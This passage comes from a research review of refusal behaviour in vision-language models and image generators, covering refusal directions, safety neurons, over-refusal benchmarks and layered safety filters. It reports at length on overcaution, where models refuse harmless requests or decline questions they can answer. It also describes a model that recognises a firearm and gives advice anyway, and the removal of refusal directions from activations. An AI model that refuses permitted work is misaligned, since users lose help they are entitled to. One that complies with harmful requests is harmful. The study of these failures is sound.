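The subtraction can produce that rise without separating the projections any further. Subtracting the same vector from every activation leaves the difference between two average projections unchanged, but it can change the cosines. A cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, and a large shared component makes every activation longer. If that component makes every activation ten times longer, the same difference in projection gives a cosine difference only a tenth as large. The low initial scores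 are therefore compatible with a large constant offset and a separation that already existed before the subtraction.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Zou and colleagues measured how the activation changed when a picture replaced a caption, while D'Incà and colleagues measured the activation's direction from zero. An activation can point towards refusal when measured from zero and still lie on the "answer" side of the boundary for text. The two teams also used very different models and defined their directions differently. The size and sign of the offset probably depend on the model, which would fit the opposite effects of pictures on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-2B.

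### Do models overlook the harmful part of a picture?

The shift account so far covers only the effect of the picture, which it treats as changing every request in roughly the same way. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, show that the wording also has an important effect. For 300 harmful image requests, they compared an explicit wording with a harmless-sounding one, keeping the picture the same. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B, the two versions had similar positions along an axis for meaning but very different positions along the refusal axis. An offset caused by the picture can't account for this difference because both versions included the same picture, so the explicit words must have raised the refusal score.

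Xiao and colleagues argue that the models give too little attention to harmful parts of a picture. In a language model, *attention* is a set of weights, adding up to 1, that determine how much each token draws on the others. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention to text tokens, while harmful image regions received only 2.98% of the attention to image tokens.

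These two percentages aren't directly comparable, because each is a share of a different total. Suppose a request has 20 text tokens and one is harmful. Equal attention would give that token 5%, so 16.23% is about three times an equal share. If a picture has 1,000 tokens and the hazard covers 10 of them, an equal share would be 1%, and 2.98% is also about three times that. If the hazard covers 100 tokens, an equal share would be 10%, and 2.98% is less than a third of that. Without knowing what fraction of the tokens were harmful, we can't tell whether they received less than an equal share of attention. The percentages also don't show how the models divided their attention between the text and the picture.

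Another problem is that the text figure comes from requests the models refused, while the image figure comes from requests they failed to refuse. The difference could therefore reflect whether the models refused as much as whether the harmful content was text or an image. A fairer comparison would include harmful pictures that the models refused. The researchers also had to find the harmful tokens differently, matching words against a list for text and using a tool that interprets image tokens for pictures. If the tool missed some harmful regions, the image figure would be too low.

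Their own review of 200 failures by Qwen3-VL-8B suggests that the model more often misjudges a hazard than overlooks it. In 63% of cases, the model responded to the risky part of the picture but missed what it meant for safety. In the other 37%, the answer ignored that part. When one user asked about swapping the parts of "this mechanical item", the model pointed out that the item was a firearm, then gave general advice anyway. More attention to the picture might not have helped, since the model had already identified the gun.

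Models can also recognise what a picture shows and still refuse to answer questions about it. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) reports that models given safety instructions often declined to answer questions about pictures, even though they answered the same questions correctly under ordinary instructions. The visual evidence still influenced their output while they declined, and suppressing the internal signals for refusal restored the answers. Whether a model complies or refuses therefore doesn't reliably show what it has recognised in a picture.

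### Are there separate safety neurons for images?

A neuron is a single number in an activation. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, the source of the refusal rates for the two Qwen models, looked for the neurons responsible for refusals. The researchers first found neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then replaced each neuron's value with its average on harmless requests and checked whether the model became less likely to refuse. Because other neurons can take over when one stops working, the researchers repeated the search up to three times, with the neurons from earlier rounds silenced each time.

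Tests with harmful text found 48 to 130 safety neurons in each of ten models, around 0.01% of all neurons or less. Tests with harmful pictures and a neutral question found between 0 and 9. The table shows how silencing each group changed average refusal rates.

| Request | Text neurons silenced | Image neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful words, with or without a picture | −43 points | About −1 point |
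| Neutral question with a harmful scene | −20 points | +5 points |

The neurons found with text therefore also account for much of the refusal when the harm is only in the picture. Silencing the image neurons had no consistent effect on new pictures, with refusal rates changing by −6.9 to +24.0 points depending on the model. The image neurons had a considerable effect on refusal for pictures from the set the researchers used to find them, so they probably respond to features of that set rather than to harm in general.

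This supports the view that the tuned backbone retains its safety training but images activate it less reliably. The study doesn't rule out some forgetting, because it didn't compare the models with their original backbones. Four of the ten models are natively multimodal, meaning their developers trained them on images and text from the start instead of adding vision to a finished language model. These four showed the same pattern, so adding vision late can't be the only cause.

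Silencing a neuron can also remove the usual wording of a refusal without changing the model's decision to refuse. The researchers compared a keyword count with an AI judge and found that some models mostly lost stock phrases such as "I cannot". The table shows changes measured by the judge, which reduces this problem.

The study also claims that text safety occupies about 5 directions in a layer's activations, while visual safety needs at least 50. The results for Qwen2.5-VL only weakly support this. Removing 5 text directions lowered refusals by 5 points, but removing 100 lowered them by only 7, so most refusals of harmful text must depend on something else. For images, removing 1 direction lowered refusals by 30 points and removing 50 lowered them by 53. Removing random directions instead lowered them by 5 and 25 points. After subtracting this random effect, removing 1 direction lowered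 refusals by 25 points and removing 50 lowered them by 28, so the first direction accounted for most of the drop.

The neuron counts are better evidence of a difference. However, a search for individual neurons can miss a mechanism spread across many of them, and the study didn't look inside the image encoders or connectors.

### Is safety just one case of a general inconsistency?

Models also give different answers to ordinary questions depending on the modality, so the safety gap might have no special cause. van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *Same Content, Different Answers*, gave 15 models the same questions as text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of both. The questions covered general knowledge, science and mathematics. For each model, the researchers counted only questions whose text it could transcribe perfectly from the picture, so misreading can't explain the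 differences. They defined consistency as

consistency = questions with the same answer in all three forms / all questions

The consistency of models' answers when the same question was presented as text and as an image ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 54.3%. Most models were more accurate with text. Inconsistency persisted on newly generated systems of equations, which no model could have seen in training, so familiarity with published test questions can't fully explain it.

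The inconsistency may have the same cause as the safety gap. In the open models, consistency tended to be higher when the internal representations of matching images and words were more alike. Van Sprang and colleagues note that they haven't shown that one causes the other. They suggest training models to bring the representations closer and checking whether consistency improves, much as Yang and colleagues did for safety.

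General inconsistency and a constant offset should affect refusals differently. If a picture simply made some decisions flip at random, a model that usually decides correctly would make more errors of both kinds. Suppose that a share *p* of decisions flips. A refusal rate *R* then becomes

*R*′ = *R* + *p*(1 − 2*R*)

This fits Qwen2.5-VL-7B surprisingly well. The changes that a harmful scene made to its refusal rates imply a *p* of 17% for harmful requests and 16% for harmless ones. The match may be a coincidence, though, because the harmful scene also gave the model a reason to refuse the harmless requests.

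Random changes in decisions can't explain why an ordinary photograph raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate for harmful requests, because they would have lowered it. To explain the effect of a blank picture on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they would have to reverse more than half of its decisions, but even choosing every answer at random would reverse only about half.

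## Why do vision-language models also refuse harmless requests?

Pictures can also make a vision-language model too cautious. Some of this over-refusal comes from the shift that even a blank picture can cause in a model's internal state, but much of it depends on what the request contains. The picture may be alarming while the question is harmless, as when a visitor asks about a zoo exhibit that includes a model dinosaur. Or the alarming part may be in the words, as when someone photographs a product and asks what it does to rats. (Image generators also refuse harmless requests, partly because of their filters.)

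*MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark for this problem, contains 300 harmless requests in three equal groups. The first group has pictures in which something looks dangerous but isn't, like the dinosaur. The second has pictures meant to discourage the harm they show, like a poster with a prohibition sign over a scene of domestic violence. The third has requests with both a sensible reading and an absurd, harmful one. For example, a user shares a photograph of a girl holding a parrot and asks whether it is safe to "put it in a cage".

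The 20 models in the test are all old now, but comparing Claude 3 Opus in two settings is still useful. It refused 30.67% of the requests through Anthropic's developer interface and 76.33% on the company's website. Much of the difference probably came from what surrounded the model, such as filters or a stricter system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message), though Li and colleagues couldn't check this. GPT-4o refused only 8% through its developer interface. A few refusals may be reasonable, because for 9% of the requests, most reviewers thought an AI couldn't answer without giving harmful content.

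### Instructions can move the threshold

*VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, measures both errors on the same 8,187 pairs of a real photograph and a text. People labelled the photograph, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe, which gave 17 patterns, such as an unsafe photograph and a safe text that are borderline together. A borderline pair refers to a harmful subject without promoting harm, and under the benchmark's rules it should get a helpful answer. For example, someone might show a page from a chemistry textbook and ask what the mixtures could make.

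Palaskar and colleagues measured refusals in Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, testing each with one instruction that stressed harmlessness and another that stressed helpfulness. The last two columns come from applying the earlier threshold model, with borderline pairs treated as harmless requests.

| Model | Instruction | Safe refused | Borderline refused | Unsafe refused | Separation *d* | Threshold *c* |
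|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmless | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpful | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmless | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpful | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |

For Gemini, the new instruction mostly raised the threshold, by 1.6, while the separation rose by only 0.3. If we use the plainly safe pairs as the harmless requests instead, the separation hardly changes, from 1.72 to 1.78. At these rates, Gemini would refuse about 1,720 fewer borderline pairs and about 990 fewer unsafe pairs over the full dataset.

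Qwen responded differently to the helpful instruction, refusing more borderline pairs and fewer unsafe ones, so both errors became more common. Moving the refusal threshold can't increase both errors. The instruction seems to have made Qwen's refusals less closely related to harm, but the results don't show why.

Instructions also made a newer Qwen model refuse harmless requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Qwen3-VL-8B refused none of 300 harmless questions adapted from VLSU without a safety prompt, but 43.7% of them with one. The prompt told the model to refuse dangerous or unethical requests, and to return placeholder coordinates when it refused to locate something in a picture.

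### Do newer models tell the difference better?

For newer models, VLSU has results on classification but not on refusals. Palaskar and colleagues asked 17 models to label each pair as safe or unsafe, with borderline pairs counting as safe. They reported accuracy and F1, a score that combines the share of unsafe pairs a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *E*)

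Here *TP* is the share of all pairs that the model correctly labels unsafe, and *E* is its overall error rate, or 1 minus its accuracy. Solving for *TP* gives

*TP* = F1 × *E* / (2(1 − F1))

The last two columns show both kinds of error, calculated from this information and the 32.8% share of pairs that are unsafe.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Unsafe pairs labelled unsafe | Other pairs labelled unsafe |
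|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.8% | 54.1% | 92% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 74.6% | 82% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67.3% | 64.1% | 89% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 70.9% | 80% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.6% | 64.7% | 93% | 46% |

The newer models raise far fewer false alarms but miss somewhat more unsafe pairs. In the threshold model, the separation rises from 0.8 for GPT-4o to 1.8 for GPT-5, so GPT-5 is better at telling safe pairs from unsafe ones as well as less quick to label pairs unsafe. GPT-4o's false alarms may be overcounted, because the team seems to have counted its occasional refusals to classify a pair as "unsafe" labels. Gemini's separation rises less, from 1.4 to 1.6, and that comparison is between a smaller model and a larger one. Human annotators reached an F1 of 91%, so even GPT-5 has plenty of room to improve.

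A model doesn't always refuse a pair it labels unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-32B labelled 93% of the unsafe pairs as unsafe but refused only 71% of them under the stricter instruction. It also labelled 46% of the other pairs as unsafe and refused about 19%.

Vision-language models may refuse harmless questions about alarming pictures partly because they fail to combine the picture with the question. The models tended to mislabel safe and borderline pairs of pictures and text when either the picture or the text was unsafe. In about a third of the errors on pairs, the model had labelled the picture and the text correctly when judging each separately.

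### When the picture contains dangerous words

Harmful text in a picture seems to trigger refusals more readily than a harmful scene does. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, models refused between 10% and 60% of harmless requests when the picture contained a written harmful request, and generally fewer when it showed a harmful scene.

In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) tested this situation on a larger scale. They turned 1,200 harmful instructions from 12 categories into pictures of text and asked 18 models to "Describe the image." They also made a harmless version of each picture by replacing a dangerous word with an ordinary one. They considered the best response to a harmful picture to be a safe completion, which describes the picture and warns about the text without repeating the dangerous part.

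| Model | Harmless pictures refused | Harmful pictures refused | Safe completion on harmful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6% | 70.4% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 14.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 13.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.5% | 20.9% | 2.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.7% | 70.3% | 0.7% |

Models in the same family can differ widely in how often they refuse. When asked only to describe harmful pictures, GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the time and GPT-5 refused 2.8% of the time. GPT-5 Nano gave safe completions most often, but still only 12.9% of the time.

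The refusal column overstates over-refusal for some models because the same response can count as both a refusal and a safe completion. Ren and colleagues counted both direct and indirect refusals, and their human baseline scored 100% on both refusal and safe completion. GPT-5 Nano's refusal and safe-completion rates are so close that most of its "refusals" were probably the cautious descriptions the researchers wanted. GPT-4.1's rates are so far apart that almost all of its refusals must have been unhelpful.

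The low rate of safe completion may not be a safety failure either. GPT-5 simply described 97.2% of the harmful pictures, probably repeating the text in many cases. OpenAI's Model Spec lets a model translate or reformat sensitive text that the user has supplied, so it may well allow this, although the benchmark's preferred response is stricter. Someone who can't read the picture, or who is worried about a friend's message, may need the exact words.

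Some refusals come from misinterpreting the task. GPT-4.1 sometimes treated the text in the picture as an instruction to carry out, even when the text was harmless. Ren and colleagues attribute most of Llama 4 Scout's poor result on harmless pictures to the same mistake.

Most small changes that left the text readable, such as rotating the picture, shrinking the font or adding a background, raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points. A noisy background raised GPT-4.1's rate from 70% to 82%. Across all the changes, the rates for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini varied by more than 25 points, while those for the GPT-5 and Gemini families varied by less than 5 on average. Translating the text had a larger effect on some models. With Chinese text, GPT-5 Nano simply described 62% of harmful pictures, down from 86%.

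Ren and colleagues conclude that models that refuse often are less stable, but part of the difference in stability comes from the models' starting refusal rates. In the threshold model, a given shift changes a refusal rate most when the rate is near 50% and least when it is near zero. A shift that raises GPT-4.1's rate from 70.4% to 82% would raise GPT-5's only from 2.8% to about 6%. GPT-5 could therefore look much steadier than GPT-4.1 even if both are equally sensitive to the noise.

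### What safety training can teach by accident

A model may refuse a harmless request because of its surface features. *Reimagining Safety Alignment with an Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines borderline requests as ones that follow the rules but have superficial features, such as sensitive words, that make refusal likely. Training can teach a model to refuse these requests if every training example with those features is paired with a refusal.

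Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGRPO*, show how severe the side effects of safety training can be. To compare their own method with older ones, they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on VLGuard, a set of image-and-text safety examples with reference answers, and another on Think-in-Safety, whose examples also include reasoning about safety. For both copies, they froze the image encoder and connector and trained the whole language model for three passes over the data. The safety score below averages three tests with harmful requests, and the ability score averages five tests of general skills.

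| Training | Safety score | Refusals on MOSSBench | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | 21.0% | 78.0 |
| VLGuard | 97.0 | 95.0% | 16.9 |
| Think-in-Safety | 97.7 | 64.0% | 52.0 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.0 | 20.0% | 78.8 |

VLGuard training raised the safety score by less than eight points and made the model refuse almost every harmless request on MOSSBench. The 4-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. Its refusal rate rose from 27.0% to 98.3% with VLGuard training and to 68.7% with Think-in-Safety training.

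Vision-language models may refuse harmless requests partly because they react to how a picture looks. According to Palaskar and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, VLGuard pairs safe pictures with both safe and unsafe texts, but it pairs unsafe pictures only with unsafe texts, so it has no unsafe pictures in requests that deserve an answer. If the training examples have the same make-up, a model that refuses whenever a picture looks alarming will be right every time it sees such a picture. Training then gives it no reason to learn to consider what the user is asking about the picture before refusing.

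Rong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it can't account for a 95% refusal rate by itself. Many MOSSBench pictures, such as the girl with the parrot, aren't alarming. The training also seems to have damaged the model more broadly. Its score on ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 91.9% to 5.6%, which is worse than guessing. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to answers in the wrong format and overfitting to the safety data. The 95% figure therefore reflects this particular way of using VLGuard, and less aggressive training might do much less harm.

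The SafeGRPO row shows that a model can score high on safety without refusing more harmless requests. SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning to reward the model for correctly judging the picture and text together and then refusing or answering accordingly, so an unnecessary refusal receives less reward.

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* tests the effect of the training data more directly, by training Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse harmful questions about a picture and harmful requests to locate something in it. The full training mixture also included harmless examples of both kinds, and refusals on MOSSBench rose only from 15.3% to 24.7%. Training without any of the safety examples in question form, harmful or harmless, raised refusals to 55.0%. MOSSBench consists of questions, so the model had apparently learned to refuse from the location requests and lacked the harmless questions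 that would have limited the effect.

In another version, the researchers removed the harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal. The model then refused between 99.8% and 100% of harmful location requests, but it also refused every harmless request in the social bias test.

Training can make a model refuse more often just because a picture is present. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* reports results for two versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B released by VLGuard's developers. The Mixed version was trained on data that included VLGuard's safety examples, and adding a blank picture raised its refusals of harmless requests from 56.8% to 71.9%. The Clean version was trained without those examples, and a blank picture lowered its refusals from 20.9% to 4.8%. The safety examples are the most likely reason for the opposite effects.

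### Does the model misread the picture, or refuse anyway?

Li and colleagues investigated what causes these refusals, using 30 harmless requests that had triggered them in Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The requests fell into three groups of ten. When the researchers asked the models to caption the images, about 35% of the captions contained errors, such as mistaking a toy gun for a real one. In the group where something only looked dangerous, supplying a correct caption often stopped the refusal. In the other two groups, the models usually still refused, even when the researchers also explained what the user meant. The sample is small, but the results suggest that better vision would fix only some over-refusal.

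*When Safety Overrides Vision* examines refusals by models that seem able to see the answer. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision on ordinary questions about pictures, with and without a "safe and cautious" instruction. The instruction told the models to decline if the picture didn't contain enough information, and didn't mention dangerous content. The results are therefore about excessive caution in general, and apply to alarming pictures only by analogy. On VQA-v2, a set of everyday questions about photographs, the instruction raised Qwen3-VL's rate of declining from 0% to 32%. For example, when asked where a bus was, the model answered "On the street" without the instruction but declined to answer with it.

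To measure how much the picture still mattered, the researchers compared the original with a heavily blurred copy:

*V*ₗ = *z*ₗ(original) − *z*ₗ(blurred)

Here *z*ₗ is the score that layer *l* gives to the first token of the model's response. If *V*ₗ is large, the original picture makes that token much more likely than the blurred one does. According to the main text, the picture's influence largely survives when the models refuse. But according to two plot captions, it weakens in the later layers of Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-v1.6 as the activations move towards refusal. Both could well be true if the picture loses only some of its influence.

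This measure can't show that the model has the information needed to answer. When a model declines, its first token is part of the refusal, perhaps the "Not" in "Not visible". A large *V*ₗ then means that the picture affects whether the model declines, which can be true even if the model has no information about where the bus is.

Changing the activations gives better evidence of cause. The researchers computed a refusal direction *r*ₗ at each layer from the difference between questions the model declined and questions it answered. They then subtracted it from the activation *h*ₗ, leaving the picture, question and weights unchanged:

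*h*′ₗ = *h*ₗ − *αr*ₗ

with *α* usually set to 1. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL under the cautious instruction. GQA asks about objects and how they relate to each other, and POPE asks whether a particular object is in the picture.

| Test | Activations | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | Unchanged | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2 | Refusal direction subtracted | 81% | 9% | 10% |
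| GQA | Unchanged | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| GQA | Refusal direction subtracted | 63% | 5% | 32% |
| POPE | Unchanged | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE | Refusal direction subtracted | 68% | 1% | 33% |

(The last row adds up to 102%, so at least one of its figures must be slightly off.)

Subtracting the direction made the model decline less often on all three tests. Adding it raised the rate of declining on VQA-v2 from 32% to 45%. Changes to later layers had much larger effects than changes to early ones. These results are good evidence that the direction helps cause the model to decline, and that the decision forms late in the network, after much of the visual processing.

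It is less clear whether the model could have answered correctly all along. On VQA-v2, correct answers rose by 18 points and wrong ones by 5, so most of the recovered answers seem to have been right. On POPE, correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would achieve on its yes-or-no questions. Either the model's caution on those questions was partly justified, or subtracting the direction also damaged its ability to answer. For Phi-3-Vision on the same test, the share of questions it declined fell from 36% to 10%, correct answers rose from 55% to 85%, and wrong answers fell from 9% to 5%, so it had been declining questions it could answer.

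## How do image generators refuse, and where do their errors come from?

Most refusals by commercial image generators come from separate models that check the request before generation and the picture after it. Each of these checks, or *layers*, stops some forbidden pictures and blocks some permitted ones, so the system's errors depend on how the developer combines the layers as well as on the model that generates the picture.

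### One request, several checks

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a first-aid poster of a nurse bandaging a bleeding arm. According to OpenAI, a language model in ChatGPT Images 2.5 first checks the request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image model receives anything. If it doesn't, a safety monitor checks the text and any uploaded pictures, the image model draws the poster, and the monitor checks the result.

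OpenAI's rules probably allow this poster, but any of the system's three checks could refuse it by mistake. The first two might be triggered by the word "bleeding", and the last by the blood in the picture. A forbidden request has to pass the same three checks. For edits, the system also checks the uploaded picture and the instruction together, since each may look harmless alone.

When OpenAI launched image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025, the first safety layer was the chat model, which could decline to call the image tool. Images 2.0 had nearly the same arrangement, except that safety classifiers did the first check.

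### A diffusion model always draws something

A diffusion generator cannot refuse a request on its own, because it can only turn noise into a picture. Developers can train the model to draw something milder, or leave forbidden material out of its training data so that it draws such things badly, but in both cases the user still gets a picture instead of a refusal.

Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an open model from Stability AI, shows what happens when the outside check is weak. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*, a benchmark for over-refusal in image generators, ran it with a widely used safety checker. The checker converts the finished picture into a CLIP vector *v* and compares it with a fixed list of vectors *u*ₖ for unsafe concepts. It blocks the picture if any similarity exceeds that concept's limit *t*ₖ:

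cos(*v*, *u*ₖ) > *t*ₖ for some *k*

The list mostly covers sexual content. The system blocked 3.0% of all harmful requests: 16.5% of the sexual ones and none of the ones about illegal activities.

OpenAI calls GPT-4o's image generation autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece, much as a language model produces text, rather than by diffusion. Such a model could in principle write a refusal instead of drawing, but OpenAI still put filters around it.

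### From word lists to reasoning monitors

DALL·E 3 had more safety layers in 2023, but most were simpler. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt for the image model, and a classifier checked the user's messages. The company also used blocklists, rewriting and picture checks for public figures and other subjects. The monitor in Images 2.0 and 2.5 can take a prompt's purpose into account, which a blocklist can't do.

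An image filter can learn to make mistakes from wrongly labelled training pictures, as one DALL·E 3 classifier did. OpenAI wanted it to detect "racy" pictures, meaning ones with nudity or sexual content. For the first version, the team labelled training pictures mainly by their prompts, so a picture counted as unsafe if a text filter had flagged its prompt. But flagged prompts can produce harmless pictures, so some of the labels were wrong. On one test set, the classifier caught 88.9% of racy pictures and also flagged 22.3% of the others.

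Better training settings cut the false alarms to 16.9%, and relabelling the data with a tool that analysed the pictures cut them to 9.6%. The final version caught 88.1% of racy pictures with 10.4% false alarms. In the threshold model from earlier, the separation *d* rose from 2.0 to 2.4. More than half of the original false alarms therefore came from poor training, and OpenAI could remove them without letting many more racy pictures through.

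The classifier also missed small details. The first version caught just 1 of 64 difficult pictures, many of which were harmless except for one small area. OpenAI then trained it on harmless pictures with a racy patch pasted in, and had it check three overlapping crops of each picture instead of only the centre. The final version caught 50 of the 64.

When a harmless prompt produced a picture that DALL·E 3's classifier flagged as suggestive, the system ran the prompt again and used the classifier to steer generation away from racy content. The user then got a picture instead of the error a plain filter would have returned. On a set of prompts chosen to produce suggestive pictures, the launch version did so only 0.7% of the time.

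### Misses multiply, wrongful refusals add up

If any layer can refuse, a forbidden picture reaches the user only when every layer misses it. A permitted picture gets through only when every layer allows it. Let layer *i* miss a share *m*ᵢ of forbidden requests and wrongly refuse a share *f*ᵢ of permitted ones. If the layers make their mistakes independently, then

under-refusal = *m*₁ × *m*₂ × … × *m*ₙ

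over-refusal = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₙ)

With layers that each miss 30% and wrongly refuse 3%, the rates change as follows.

| Layers | Under-refusal | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 9% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 8.7% |

This is a good bargain if the layers really are independent. If they tend to miss the same requests, a second layer adds less. For two layers whose misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

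*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two layers each miss 30% of forbidden requests and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they let through 19.5% of those requests, compared with 9% if the misses were independent. Correlated false alarms reduce over-refusal, because more of the wrongful refusals fall on the same requests. At the same correlation, over-refusal would be 4.5% instead of 5.9%.

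OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough detail to measure the correlation. OpenAI generated pictures from 3,112 prompts designed to break its rules, and an AI grader judged each picture ten times. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught the pictures that the grader found in violation. It did the same for thinking mode, repeating some prompts to collect more violations. The last column of the table is the product of the two layers' separate miss rates.

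| Mode | Violating pictures | Image layer missed | Prompt layer missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 685 | 12.7% | 22.8% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Thinking | 464 | 23.1% | 52.2% | 12.5% | 12.0% |

The two layers' misses are surprisingly close to independent, with a correlation of about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. This makes sense if one layer checks mainly the prompt and the other the image, since an innocent-sounding prompt can produce an obviously forbidden image. But the grader could miss the same violations as the filters, particularly if OpenAI built them from similar models. A violation that all of them missed would not appear in the table.

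There is much more overlap between the filters and the generator's own training. The share of prompts that end in a forbidden picture on the user's screen is

unsafe pictures shown = *g* × *m*

where *g* is the chance that the generator draws a forbidden picture and *m* is the share of those pictures that the filters miss. In instant mode this gives 22.0% × 3.9%, or about 0.9%. Thinking mode, with its safe completions, lowers *g* to 6.7%. If the filters had gone on missing 3.9%, only 0.26% of prompts would have ended badly. Instead they missed 12.5%, and the result was about 0.8%, hardly better than instant mode.

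The filters would have blocked violating pictures for 21.1% of prompts in instant mode but only 5.8% in thinking mode. Thinking mode probably tones down the obvious violations, which the filters would have caught anyway, and leaves the subtle ones, so its main benefit is that more people get a picture.

### What the chat model's refusals cost

OpenAI's figures for GPT-4o show the benefits and drawbacks of adding a safety layer. It ran its tests once with only the filters on prompts and finished pictures, and once with the chat model's refusals added. It used three sets of prompts: thousands of conversations in which outside testers tried to bypass the safeguards, synthetic conversations about each of its policies, and text prompts meant to reflect real use.

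| Prompts | Layers | Rule-breaking output | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Filters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Outside testers | Filters and chat model | 2.9% | 14.4% |
| Synthetic | Filters | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| Synthetic | Filters and chat model | 2.5% | 17.0% |
| Realistic | Filters | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| Realistic | Filters and chat model | 6.8% | 0.7% |

On the testers' prompts, the chat model stopped 36% of the violations that the filters missed, and more than doubled the wrongful refusals. A chat model working alone would probably catch far more than 36% of harmful requests, so those that got past the filters were likely hard for it too. On synthetic prompts, the chat model stopped only 19% of the remaining violations.

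The threshold model suggests that the chat model made the system stricter but no better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones. On the testers' prompts, the threshold *c* fell from 1.6 to 1.1, and the separation *d* fell slightly, from 3.3 to 3.0. At the original separation, OpenAI could have reached 2.9% violations by tightening the filters, with about 9% wrongful refusals instead of 14.4%. The calculation assumes that OpenAI computed the violation rate over forbidden requests and the wrongful-refusal rate over permitted ones, which its definitions suggest but don't state.

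Ordinary users would have noticed much less of this. On the realistic prompts, the chat model raised wrongful refusals by only 0.3 percentage points and lowered violations by the same amount.

Most of the extra refusals were about subjects other than sex. On the outside testers' prompts about erotic content, the chat model raised wrongful refusals from 8.8% to 11.6%, much less than the overall increase. OpenAI's filters were already fairly strict on erotic content.

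Some wrongful refusals were deliberate. To enforce GPT-4o's ban on editing photographs of children, OpenAI built a classifier to sort uploads into photographs of children, photographs of adults, and everything else, and set it to label doubtful cases as children. In a test, it correctly identified 97% of the children but only 78% of the adults. ChatGPT could therefore refuse to edit a young-looking adult's portrait. OpenAI accepted that error because mistaking a child for an adult is much worse. Improving the image model wouldn't have fixed it, because the error came from the classifier.

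### Fewer unsafe pictures, and a missing number

For Images 2.5, OpenAI tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures.

| Model | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

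Images 2.0 does worse here than the 0.9% in its own system card, presumably because the prompts differ. The new models' improvement could be luck, since none of the differences in the last column is statistically significant. For sexual content, the drop from 2.07% to Sunburst's 0.52% fits a test of 193 prompts in which the number of bad pictures fell only from four to one. The zero for extremism fits a test of only 39 prompts, which even a system that failed 7% of the time could get through without a mistake.

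Sunburst was weakest on wrongdoing, both violent and non-violent, where it showed an unsafe picture for 2.86% of prompts. Of the prompts that ended in either a block or an unsafe picture, the system blocked 78% for wrongdoing and 99% for sexual content. Nudity is visible in a picture, but a picture that helps someone commit fraud may look like an ordinary document.

These rates are far below the 26.4% that Lee and colleagues measured for GPT-5's pictures on UniSAFE. The two tests used different systems, prompts and standards, and OpenAI counted violations of its own policy. OpenAI's prompts also seem less likely to produce a bad picture than Lee and colleagues' screened scenarios, since Images 2.0 in instant mode drew something acceptable for 78% of the prompts it was tested on, even with no filters. The 1% figure is useful for comparing OpenAI's models but a poor estimate of how often harmful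 requests succeed in general.

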